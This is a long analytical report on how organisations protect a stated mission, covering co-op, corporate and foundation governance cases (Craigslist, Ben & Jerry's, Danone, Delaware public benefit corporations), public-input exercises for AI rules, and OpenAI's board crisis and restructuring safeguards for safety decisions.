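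Five current and former members sued 16 directors in 2011. They argued mainly that the board had broken the Co-op's rules by adopting the boycott without the staff's consent, and had therefore exceeded its powers and breached its fiduciary duties. They asked the court to declare the boycott void, bar the board from enforcing it and make the directors pay damages. In the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Olympia Food Co-op Factsheet* (2014), the directors' lawyers complained that the five had gone to court instead of using the petition. The evidence conflicted on whether anyone had collected signatures, and how many.

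The case lasted about eight and a half years. A judge first dismissed it under a state law against lawsuits that target free speech. The state's Supreme Court struck down that law in 2015 and sent the case back without deciding whether the boycott was lawful, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *State Supreme Court Strikes Down Washington's Anti-SLAPP Statute* (2015) explains. Another judge dismissed the case in 2018 because the members had not shown enough harm to the Co-op. They had evidence of only three people leaving or no longer shopping there.

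In February 2020 the state's Court of Appeals upheld that dismissal for different reasons. By 2017 every director the members had sued had left the board, so an order against them would not have affected the boycott. The court also applied the business judgment rule, under which judges don't overturn decisions that directors had the power to make and made in good faith. The bylaws let the board "adopt major policy changes" and resolve conflicts when all else had failed. The court found nothing in the 1993 policy that took that power away when the staff were deadlocked. The members objected that the directors had pursued their own political aims, but Glasgow replied that disloyalty normally requires a financial interest, and there was no evidence of one.

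No court decided whether the boycott promoted social justice. The rule about staff consent was much more definite, but it did not stop the board, because the board also had a general power over policy. An AI developer's published promise to test each model for six months would have the same weakness if its directors could change the policy whenever they thought it necessary.

The members who opposed the boycott could also petition for a vote, stand for the board or vote for directors who would end the boycott. Losing would give them no reason to think the majority's view of social justice was right, but they could accept that the majority was entitled to act on it.

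### Who votes for humanity?

A cooperative's vote can authorise one reading of its purpose on behalf of its members, but most people in its community may not be members. Even the principle of "concern for community" leaves the decision to the members. The growers whose goods the Olympia Food Co-op refused to sell had no vote there. Mondragon had operations in 18 countries in 2013, and most of its workers abroad were not members.

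For an AI developer, this gap would be much wider. If OpenAI made every ChatGPT user a member, a billion people could vote, but most of humanity still could not. A model can also harm people who never use it, so they have as strong a claim to be heard as its users do.

Developers have instead asked samples of the public for their views. Daly (2026) notes in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that OpenAI has also called for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI. The table lists five of the larger exercises. The figures for Meta's first forum come from *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Landemore. The other figures come from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*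 and Anthropic (2026).

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality | Views after group discussion |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Rules for a chatbot | A test model and, later, one principle for Claude |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should treat users | Views before and after discussion |
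| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four answers is best | Some changes to its rules for models |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 51,993 Americans | Hopes, fears and regulation | Published survey results |

A random sample of 1,000 people estimates a population's average view to within about three percentage points, even if the population is all of humanity. Sample size therefore matters less than whom the developer asked, what it asked them and what it did with the answers.

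A 2023 exercise run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, came closest to letting the public write the rules. The organisers invited Americans who had some familiarity with generative AI to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and statements they judged irrelevant or unclear, which left 275.

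Software then sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other that agreed. The organisers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, a cutoff they chose so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own. If 95% of each group agreed with a statement, it scored 0.90 and passed. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agreed, it scored 0.57 and failed, even though a majority of each group supported it.

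This method protects a minority, but it also removes the questions people most need decided. The conflicting statements that failed for lack of consensus in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* include one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The choice between them is close to the question of whether benefiting "all of humanity" means increasing the total benefit or benefiting each person, which the mission also leaves open.

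The exercise did have effects. Anthropic trained a small model on the public's principles, and Huang and colleagues found it less biased on nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's principles, and equally good at language and mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) announced that the company had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution, the document of principles it uses to train the model. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution of January 2026 and, according to Landemore, consulted outside experts and Claude but not the public.

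OpenAI's exercise changed its actual rules, though OpenAI kept control of the result. Participants ranked sample answers to difficult requests, and an OpenAI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. But the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the Model Spec itself matches people's views.

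OpenAI's staff then reviewed proposals for narrowing the remaining differences. They accepted a change on political content for broad audiences but not proposals on tailored political content or erotica, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update*. The participants never saw the final proposals. OpenAI had reason to be cautious because someone who ranks answers one at a time may not consider what happens when a billion people can get the same answer. But participants whose proposals it rejected could not force a vote by collecting signatures.

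*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes the more general point that democratic legitimacy depends on people being able to withdraw their consent later as well as having a say at the start. A single survey is an especially weak form of consent when views are unstable. Several teams that OpenAI funded to test public input found that opinions changed often, "even day-to-day", according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*.

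None of the five exercises in the table asked people when to release a particular model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists "how and when to release models" among the choices that a small share of the people affected now make for everyone. Anthropic's large survey came closest to asking this, but the safety team and the product team could both cite it to support their case. When asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity's interests, 44% of Americans put prioritising safety over growth among their top three answers, and 27% chose slowing development. But 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, which the product team would call a reason to hurry. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

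Landemore proposes a more ambitious process that begins with a fast worldwide consultation through chatbots, followed by online deliberation and then citizens' assemblies. She concedes that the early stages would leave many people out, but points out that the first democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. The comparison helps her case only if a later stage has the power to make corrections. Her proposal gives that role to a global assembly, which could replace the earlier drafts, but she accepts that no court could enforce the result.

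An assembly would also be too slow to review every release, and it might need confidential test results to review them well. It could more plausibly do what the Co-operative Bank did and set rules in advance for the company's staff to apply. For example, it could decide whether a developer may release a model whose behaviour in tests nobody can explain, and who may grant exceptions. Its members would have to vote on how much risk to accept in return for earlier benefits, and some would be outvoted. If the organisers kept only the statements on which nearly everyone agreed, those statements probably wouldn't settle the two teams' dispute.

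## What happens when a company's protected mission conflicts with its owners' interests?

The investors who own an AI company mostly want a return on their money, which can conflict with a mission to benefit everyone. Companies have tried to protect a mission from their owners with a special legal form, a contract or an independent committee. In the disputes that followed, who could sue and who could remove the directors usually mattered more than the wording of the mission.

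### Craigslist and its minority shareholder

Craigslist, the American classified advertising website, was an ordinary Delaware corporation that its managers ran largely as a community service. It charged for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York, but nearly everything else was free. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned most of the shares and controlled the board. The auction company eBay bought 28.4% in 2004 for $32 million, half of which went to Newmark and Buckmaster.

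In 2007 eBay launched a rival classifieds site in the United States, as its agreement with Craigslist allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, and it refused. On 1 January 2008 they used their control of the board to adopt three measures. A rights plan, or "poison pill", stopped eBay from buying more shares and made it hard to sell its stake to a single buyer. A change to board elections prevented eBay from electing a director on its own. The third measure gave new shares to any shareholder who granted Craigslist first refusal on their existing ones. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted but eBay did not, so eBay's stake shrank to 24.9%.

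The two directors defended the poison pill by arguing that, after they died, eBay might buy shares from their heirs and abandon Craigslist's public-service mission to make more money. The judge, Chandler (2010), rejected this argument in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*. He admired their wish to serve communities, but said they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from a shareholder who wanted a return. He held that directors of such a company must promote its value for shareholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He cancelled the poison pill and the share offer but let the change to board elections stand, partly because eBay had agreed to lose its power to block such changes if it competed with Craigslist.

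The ruling left Craigslist's managers more freedom than that sentence suggests. Judges normally accept any rational claim that generosity to others will eventually benefit shareholders, and Craigslist's free listings attracted the audience that made other advertisers willing to pay. Nobody ordered Craigslist to charge more. Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they openly rejected maximising the company's value while restricting a shareholder who wanted it maximised. Chandler also found that they had really meant to punish eBay for competing and had used the company's culture as a pretext. He might have been more sympathetic to a sincere defence of the mission, but his legal reasoning suggests that it would still have failed.

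### Delaware's public benefit corporation

In 2013, Delaware gave companies like Craigslist another option by creating the public benefit corporation (PBC). Section 362 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC to name one or more "specific public benefits" in its certificate of incorporation. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The statute does not define "specific", and Anthropic's certificate names "the long-term benefit of humanity".

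Section 365 requires directors to balance the company's public benefit against other interests, but protects them from most complaints about how they do so. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The law would therefore protect an informed, disinterested AI company board whether it released a model in March or June.

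Under section 365, owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest over balancing, so a director who owns shares can still be "disinterested" even if an early release could make those shares more valuable. A director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so a developer that wanted its directors to face more risk for neglecting the mission could state in its certificate that such a failure counts as disloyalty.

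A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and the results. The board chooses those standards, and the company does not have to publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

Under section 367, only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. Shareholders of an unlisted company worth $500 billion would need $10 billion of shares to sue, but only $2 million once it was listed. Going public therefore makes it much easier to sue over a PBC's mission, although it also brings in many more investors who want a return.

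No court appears to have enforced a PBC's stated benefit on the merits. The closest case is *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in July 2026. It concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and was short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million in a deal that would also turn its debts to them into shares. The deal raised their stake from around 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026).

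When directors of an ordinary company sell control of it, they must seek the best price they can reasonably get for shareholders. Lawyers call this the Revlon duty, after a 1986 case. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) explains that the judge, Nathan Cook, had to reconcile this duty with a public benefit corporation's (PBC's) duty to balance interests. He held that the Revlon duty does not apply to a PBC's directors. He also suggested that courts might review such sales more closely than other PBC decisions. The law firm Reed Smith notes that he dismissed every claim under the protection section 365 gives directors, without working out how that closer review would operate.

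The decision lets a PBC's board turn down the highest bidder in favour of one who would look after the mission, a freedom Craigslist's directors lacked. But the same protection also lets the board give the mission very little weight. The judge did not have to decide whether the deal was good for international students. A PBC's certificate can change this default, as OpenAI's does by putting the mission first on safety and security.

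PBC status might not have saved Craigslist's poison pill either. Chandler found no evidence that Newmark and Buckmaster had seriously considered any alternatives, so they would have struggled to show that their decision was informed.

### The contract that protected Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, had campaigned on military spending and gay rights long before the consumer goods company Unilever agreed to buy it in 2000. Unilever (2000) valued the deal at $326 million. *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012) calls it a legend that corporate law forced the directors to accept, and says the story comes up regularly in debates about new legal forms for companies with a social purpose. The directors won unusual protection for the company's mission.

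That protection is in the merger agreement, which co-founder Ben Cohen later filed in court with the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022). Ben & Jerry's kept its own board of 11, including seven independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever appointed one director and the chief executive, who also sat on the board. Unilever's American subsidiary, Conopco, became the sole shareholder. Conopco promised to elect the independent directors' candidates and to remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked in writing.

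The agreement gave the board "primary responsibility" for preserving and enhancing the company's historical social mission. The board could also stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing ingredients, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably found that the action would damage the essential integrity of the brand. But Conopco had final authority over the annual business plan and "primary responsibility" for finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not give to the board.

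Many decisions affect both a company's mission and its finances, and the Ben & Jerry's agreement had no general rule for settling them. The mission was too broad to settle them either. The company's new articles of incorporation committed it to "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice".

The arrangement worked tolerably for about 20 years. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief by the company's charity and independent directors, credits the board with keeping a Vermont factory open and resisting cheaper ingredients. These successes involved specific decisions about products and plants, and neither seems to have cost Unilever much.

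In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory because selling there was "inconsistent" with its values. Almost a year later, its owner, Unilever, sold the Israeli business to Avi Zinger, the local licensee, who would keep selling in the territory. Unilever called the sale a financial and operational decision. Ben & Jerry's board said the sale violated the merger agreement and sued Unilever in July 2022.

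Each side could find support in the agreement. The board was responsible for the mission and could block some uses of the trademark, but that power covered actions by the chief executive, and Unilever had made this sale itself. The judge refused to stop the sale because the harm to Ben & Jerry's was "too speculative", according to CBS News' *Judge rejects Ben & Jerry's bid to block ice cream sales*. He doubted that customers would be confused, because the products would carry new Hebrew and Arabic trademarks. He therefore did not have to decide which side had read the agreement correctly.

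The two sides settled that December. According to the foundation's brief, Unilever agreed to respect the board's primary responsibility and to work in good faith to protect the mission. It also agreed to make charitable payments, including $2 million a year for at least ten years to a group that supports Palestinian farmers.

### Who could sue for the mission

The independent directors sued Unilever again in November 2024. They alleged that it had blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and had threatened to dismantle the board if the statement went out. They later alleged that Unilever had also stopped a post because it mentioned Donald Trump, and had pushed out the chief executive, David Stever, for cooperating with the board. Unilever denied censoring the company and said Stever had resigned voluntarily.

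In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum, which became the owner of Ben & Jerry's. Within ten days Magnum adopted new rules on who could serve as an independent director, including a nine-year limit, and used them to remove the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. The directors argue that Magnum removed her without the written request the merger agreement requires. Magnum replied that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

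Unilever's lawyer on the 2000 deal to buy Ben & Jerry's expected the Ben & Jerry's board to be permanent. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation quotes him as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever and part of an eighth. The agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The judge acknowledged that the board's authority over parts of the company was "in tension with" the limits on its power to sue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over missed payments under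 the 2022 settlement.

The table shows how the main provisions of the 2000 agreement have fared.

| Subject | What the agreement provides | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" | No court has ruled on what this covers |
| Finance and operations | Conopco has "primary responsibility" | Unilever relied on this to sell the Israeli business |
| Removing directors | Conopco needs a written request from a majority of the director's class | Magnum used eligibility rules instead, which the directors may challenge |
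| Money for the foundation | Payments continue after ten years unless its work is no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever" | The foundation says that Magnum stopped its funding, and the company plans to replace it |
| Lawsuits | Named people may enforce certain sections | The list omits the social mission, and most claims failed |

The agreement's provision on lawsuits mattered most. It lets individual directors enforce the rules on appointing and removing directors. But the only parties to the agreement were Ben & Jerry's and two companies on Unilever's side, so Ben & Jerry's itself would have to enforce the promises about its mission against its owner.

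Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their experience in areas such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said that the company had added them improperly and that the dispute was about whether it would still "take stands that not everybody agrees with". A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement and that the company remained committed to its progressive values.

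Both sides still claim to serve the mission. Magnum calls Ben & Jerry's a "bold voice for social justice" under its ownership, according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026). Mittal has sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation, accusing them of vilifying her for supporting Palestinian rights. In September 2026, Magnum accused her of abusive and discriminatory conduct as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on these accusations or on the remaining claims about payments and eligibility.

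An AI developer could easily repeat the mistake in the 2000 agreement. Suppose its investors gave an independent board primary responsibility for safety and kept primary responsibility for operations. A release date involves both, so the safety team and the product team could each cite the contract in a dispute over it. It would help if the contract said that the independent board decides whenever tests reveal unexplained behaviour, and that the board can go to court to enforce this right. The contract would also have to stop the investors from changing who is eligible to serve on the board. Any body whose influence depends on board seats faces the risk of such changes, including Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

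### Danone's mission committee

In France, a 2019 law lets a company become a *société à mission*, or mission company, by writing a purpose and social and environmental objectives into its articles. A committee separate from the board, with at least one employee on it, must monitor whether the company pursues these objectives, and an independent outside body checks the results. If the company falls short, a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to make it stop using the title. This gives outsiders a right they lack in Delaware, but the only penalty is losing the title.

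In June 2020, the food producer Danone became the first listed company to adopt the status, with more than 99% of shareholders' votes in favor. Its purpose was to bring health through food to as many people as possible, and it added four objectives on healthier products, the environment, its employees and inclusive growth. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired the mission committee. Emmanuel Faber, Danone's chairman and chief executive, told shareholders that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist best known for arguing that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits.

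Danone's share price fell by roughly a quarter in 2020, while competitors such as Nestlé did much better. That November, Faber announced a reorganisation that would cut up to 2,000 jobs. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, then campaigned for new leadership. In early March 2021, the board decided that Faber would step down as chief executive but remain chairman. Two weeks later, it removed him from both positions.

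The mission committee could not prevent Faber's departure, because its job was to monitor the objectives, not to choose executives. It is also unclear whether the mission required it to try. The investors complained about weak results and poor management, and said they did not oppose the mission. Danone kept its legal status and its objectives after Faber left. This could mean that the mission did not depend on one man, or that shareholders will support a mission as long as it does not cost them much. The June 2020 vote is weak evidence for either reading, since it did not test how much profit shareholders would give up.

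### Do several goals amount to none?

Some economists and lawyers think companies should not have missions of this kind. Michael Jensen set out the classic argument in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). He pointed out that nobody can maximise two things at once unless they always rise and fall together. A company that keeps cutting its prices, for example, will eventually lose profit as it gains market share. Managers who must maximise both have no way to choose a price, so they effectively have no goal. Jensen wanted managers to maximise the company's long-term market value, and to treat employees, customers and communities well because that value depends on them.

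Jensen's view is attractive because it gives managers a definite answer. Suppose that three more months of testing would cost an AI company $300 million and lower the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. If an accident would cost the company $20 billion, the testing saves it an expected $200 million, which is less than it costs, so a manager who follows Jensen releases the model now. A manager who must balance profit against public safety could defend either choice, and nobody could show that it was wrong.

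But suppose the accident would also do $80 billion of damage to people outside the company, which it would never have to pay for. Testing would then prevent $1 billion of expected harm at a cost of $300 million, yet under Jensen's rule, the company should still release the model without testing. Jensen accepted that his argument does not hold when a company can harm others without paying for it, and he left it to governments to set rules that make companies pay. This division of labour is reasonable where such rules exist, but much less reassuring for a new technology whose risks regulators do not yet understand.

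His logic also applies only to goals that have been neither ranked nor weighted against each other. A company can pursue profit within a fixed limit on risk, consider profit only when two options are equally safe, or count a dollar of harm to outsiders the same as a dollar of its own losses. Any of these rules would determine the manager's choice, but neither Delaware's statute nor a mission to "benefit all of humanity" includes one.

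Corporate law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that broad purposes make managers less accountable, because managers can cite the social purpose to excuse poor financial results and the need for profit to excuse neglecting that purpose. They also expect the people the purpose is meant to help to gain very little, since managers' pay and jobs still depend mostly on shareholders.

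Bebchuk and Tallarita studied a 2019 statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, in which 181 of them promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. They asked each company who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said that the board had not. Boards normally vote on major changes, so the companies probably did not expect to change much. Some may have believed that they already behaved this way, which would also explain why they did not hold a vote.

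*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), a later study by Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Tallarita, has stronger evidence because it looks at what directors did when they had a choice. It examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms, all in states whose laws allowed directors to consider employees and communities. The directors negotiated higher prices for shareholders and often benefited personally, but they rarely obtained any protection for employees against dismissal.

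The Danone and Ben & Jerry's cases support only half of the objection. As Bebchuk and Tallarita would predict, the companies' missions gave outsiders little protection from the owners. But the missions did not free managers from accountability to the owners. Danone's board removed Faber less than nine months after the company adopted its new status. At an AI company with ordinary investors, the greater risk may therefore be that investors will replace executives who take the mission seriously, rather than that executives will use it to avoid accountability.

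### Replies from defenders of PBCs and foundations

Defenders of the PBC answer that the laws in the 2021 study only allowed directors to consider other interests, whereas a PBC's directors must do so. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks this difference matters, but he has also warned that investors still elect the directors and that the form will work only if enough investors care about the benefit. Colin Mayer, an economist at Oxford, replied to Bebchuk and Tallarita that a company should commit to a definite purpose in its articles and make its board answerable for achieving it. He distinguishes this from telling managers to treat everyone well. His reply is persuasive for a company with a purpose as definite as Queen of Angels Hospital's, which was to run a hospital, but less so for one that promises to benefit humanity.

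Investors have been willing to accept the PBC form. Michael Dorff and two colleagues, in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), found nearly 300 PBCs that had raised venture capital between 2013 and 2019. When Veeva, a listed software company, asked its shareholders in 2021 whether to become a PBC, about 99% of the votes were in favour. But investors may accept PBCs because the form rarely costs them anything. Reporting has also been poor. J. Haskell Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) examined similar companies in states that require an annual public report and found that fewer than a tenth had complied.

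Foundation ownership addresses the problem that defeated Ben & Jerry's independent directors. A foundation that holds most of the votes can replace a company's directors, and other investors cannot replace the foundation. Several large European companies have such owners, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, compares Danish companies owned by foundations with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer. This is good evidence that a company can survive without owners who want to get rich. It is weaker evidence that foundations cause the difference, because founders may be more likely to give a foundation a company that is already stable and successful.

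Foundation ownership could also leave managers with nobody to answer to. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen tested this in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) and found that companies performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers, for instance because different people sat on the two boards. So a foundation can hold managers to account, but it does so less well when the managers are in effect supervising themselves.

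Even a strong foundation does not necessarily use its power for a social mission. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, and its purposes include supporting science and humanitarian work and providing a stable basis for its companies. In 2025 Novo Nordisk lost ground to Eli Lilly in the weight-loss drug market, and its share price fell sharply. The foundation wanted to replace more of the board than the directors would accept, so the chairman and six other independent directors agreed to leave. The foundation's own chairman then became chairman of the company. The foundation acted quickly, as investors had at Danone, and for much the same commercial reasons.

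## Has OpenAI's mission decided any dispute over safety or deployment?

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, much as a foundation controls Novo Nordisk, and its board has also turned against the company's leadership. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

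### The removal of Sam Altman

Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman. Their public statement gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It reaffirmed their commitment to the mission but named no product, release or safety test.

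In a 2024 interview, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported an example in The Wall Street Journal in 2025. Altman had told the board that a joint safety panel of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the records, she found approval for only one.

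On this account the mission mattered indirectly, because directors cannot judge whether a model will benefit humanity if they don't know how the company tested it. But any company's board could dismiss a chief executive for misleading it, whatever its mission. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the removal for OpenAI's new board. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed the removal to a "loss of trust" and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. In May 2024, however, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that Altman's behaviour had made it harder for the board to uphold the mission.

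More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring Altman back. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. They accused the directors of lacking "care for our mission and employees" and said the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

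The directors had a point if the mission is read literally. The Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI helps someone else reach a good outcome, so the company could in principle serve it by closing. But closing might not have helped in November 2023, because many of the staff were ready to continue the same research at Microsoft, an ordinary company that answers to its shareholders. Even a director who distrusted Altman might have preferred keeping him at OpenAI under a new board to that outcome. The case for refusing to reinstate him would have been stronger if the staff had been likely to scatter.

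The employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. This makes the number of signatures weak evidence of what the mission required, even if the employees' appeal to it was sincere.

Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the removal. Investors considered suing, although OpenAI had warned them to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". On 21 November the directors agreed to Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on the board and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

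The directors gave way because they would otherwise have been in charge of an organisation with hardly any staff, not because anyone had shown them that they had misread the mission. They had the legal power to dismiss Altman but no legal way to make researchers work for his replacement.

According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, the dismissal also reportedly made investors balk at the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI responded with a plan to remove that control. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least that November. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware could still block the plan, so they had the leverage to set conditions.

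### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and in October 2025 the two officials agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring. In return, OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said these conditions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

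The condition that matters most in a dispute over a release is that the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Under the company's agreement with the California Department of Justice, they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". If the safety team's request for three more months of testing reached these directors, the product team could not argue that an early release would earn investors more. It could still argue that people would benefit sooner, or that a careless rival would otherwise take the lead. Both arguments are about the mission, so the directors could still approve the release on those grounds.

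Whether the duty applies also depends on how the directors classify a decision. The California agreement does not define "safety and security issues", and on everything else directors go back to balancing the mission against shareholders' interests. Releasing a model that behaved strangely in tests is surely a safety issue and setting its subscription price surely isn't, but other decisions are harder to classify, such as how much computing power to reserve for testing or whether to lobby against a proposed safety law. Not For Private Gain regretted that the duty does not explicitly cover lobbying.

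The agreements also protect the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can also require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

An approval right and a power to halt can have different results when a committee is busy or badly informed. Under an approval right, a model stays in the laboratory until the committee agrees, whereas under a power to halt, the company releases it unless the committee objects. A contract between the nonprofit and the company is supposed to set out the approval right, but OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

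The power to overrule the thresholds is valuable because nobody can foresee every danger when writing a rule. But if a committee stops a release that the rules allow, the only other standard in the agreement is the mission. The hardest cases therefore depend on the same phrase that failed to settle the two teams' argument.

### Directors with two jobs

The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, must sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives its papers. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*. The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards.

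On safety issues, the nine directors who sit on both boards must put the mission first and disregard investors, whichever board they are acting for, so the overlap should not formally affect those decisions. But these directors also help decide which issues count as safety issues, and they must consider investors on all the others, sometimes in the same meeting. The agreement requires them to take yearly training on their duties to each board.

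The overlap also weakens the nonprofit's main power over the company, which is to appoint and remove its directors. If the company's board neglected the mission, most of the people who could replace it would be its own members. Of the ten directors serving before Christiano arrived, Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

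Investors have some power over the board too. Shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit held about 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, so roughly nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote against a director it supported. Such a vote would be hard to win, but it will get easier if the company keeps issuing stock, because the nonprofit's share will shrink.

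The nonprofit has its own financial interest, because it will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The mission-only duty is meant to prevent that by excluding the interests of all stockholders, including the nonprofit. But a director could argue that a richer nonprofit can pay for more research on diseases, which also benefits humanity. The same reasoning let the product team defend profit as a way to fund the mission, and the agreement does not address it.

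Several other conditions let officials check on OpenAI. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or give up control.

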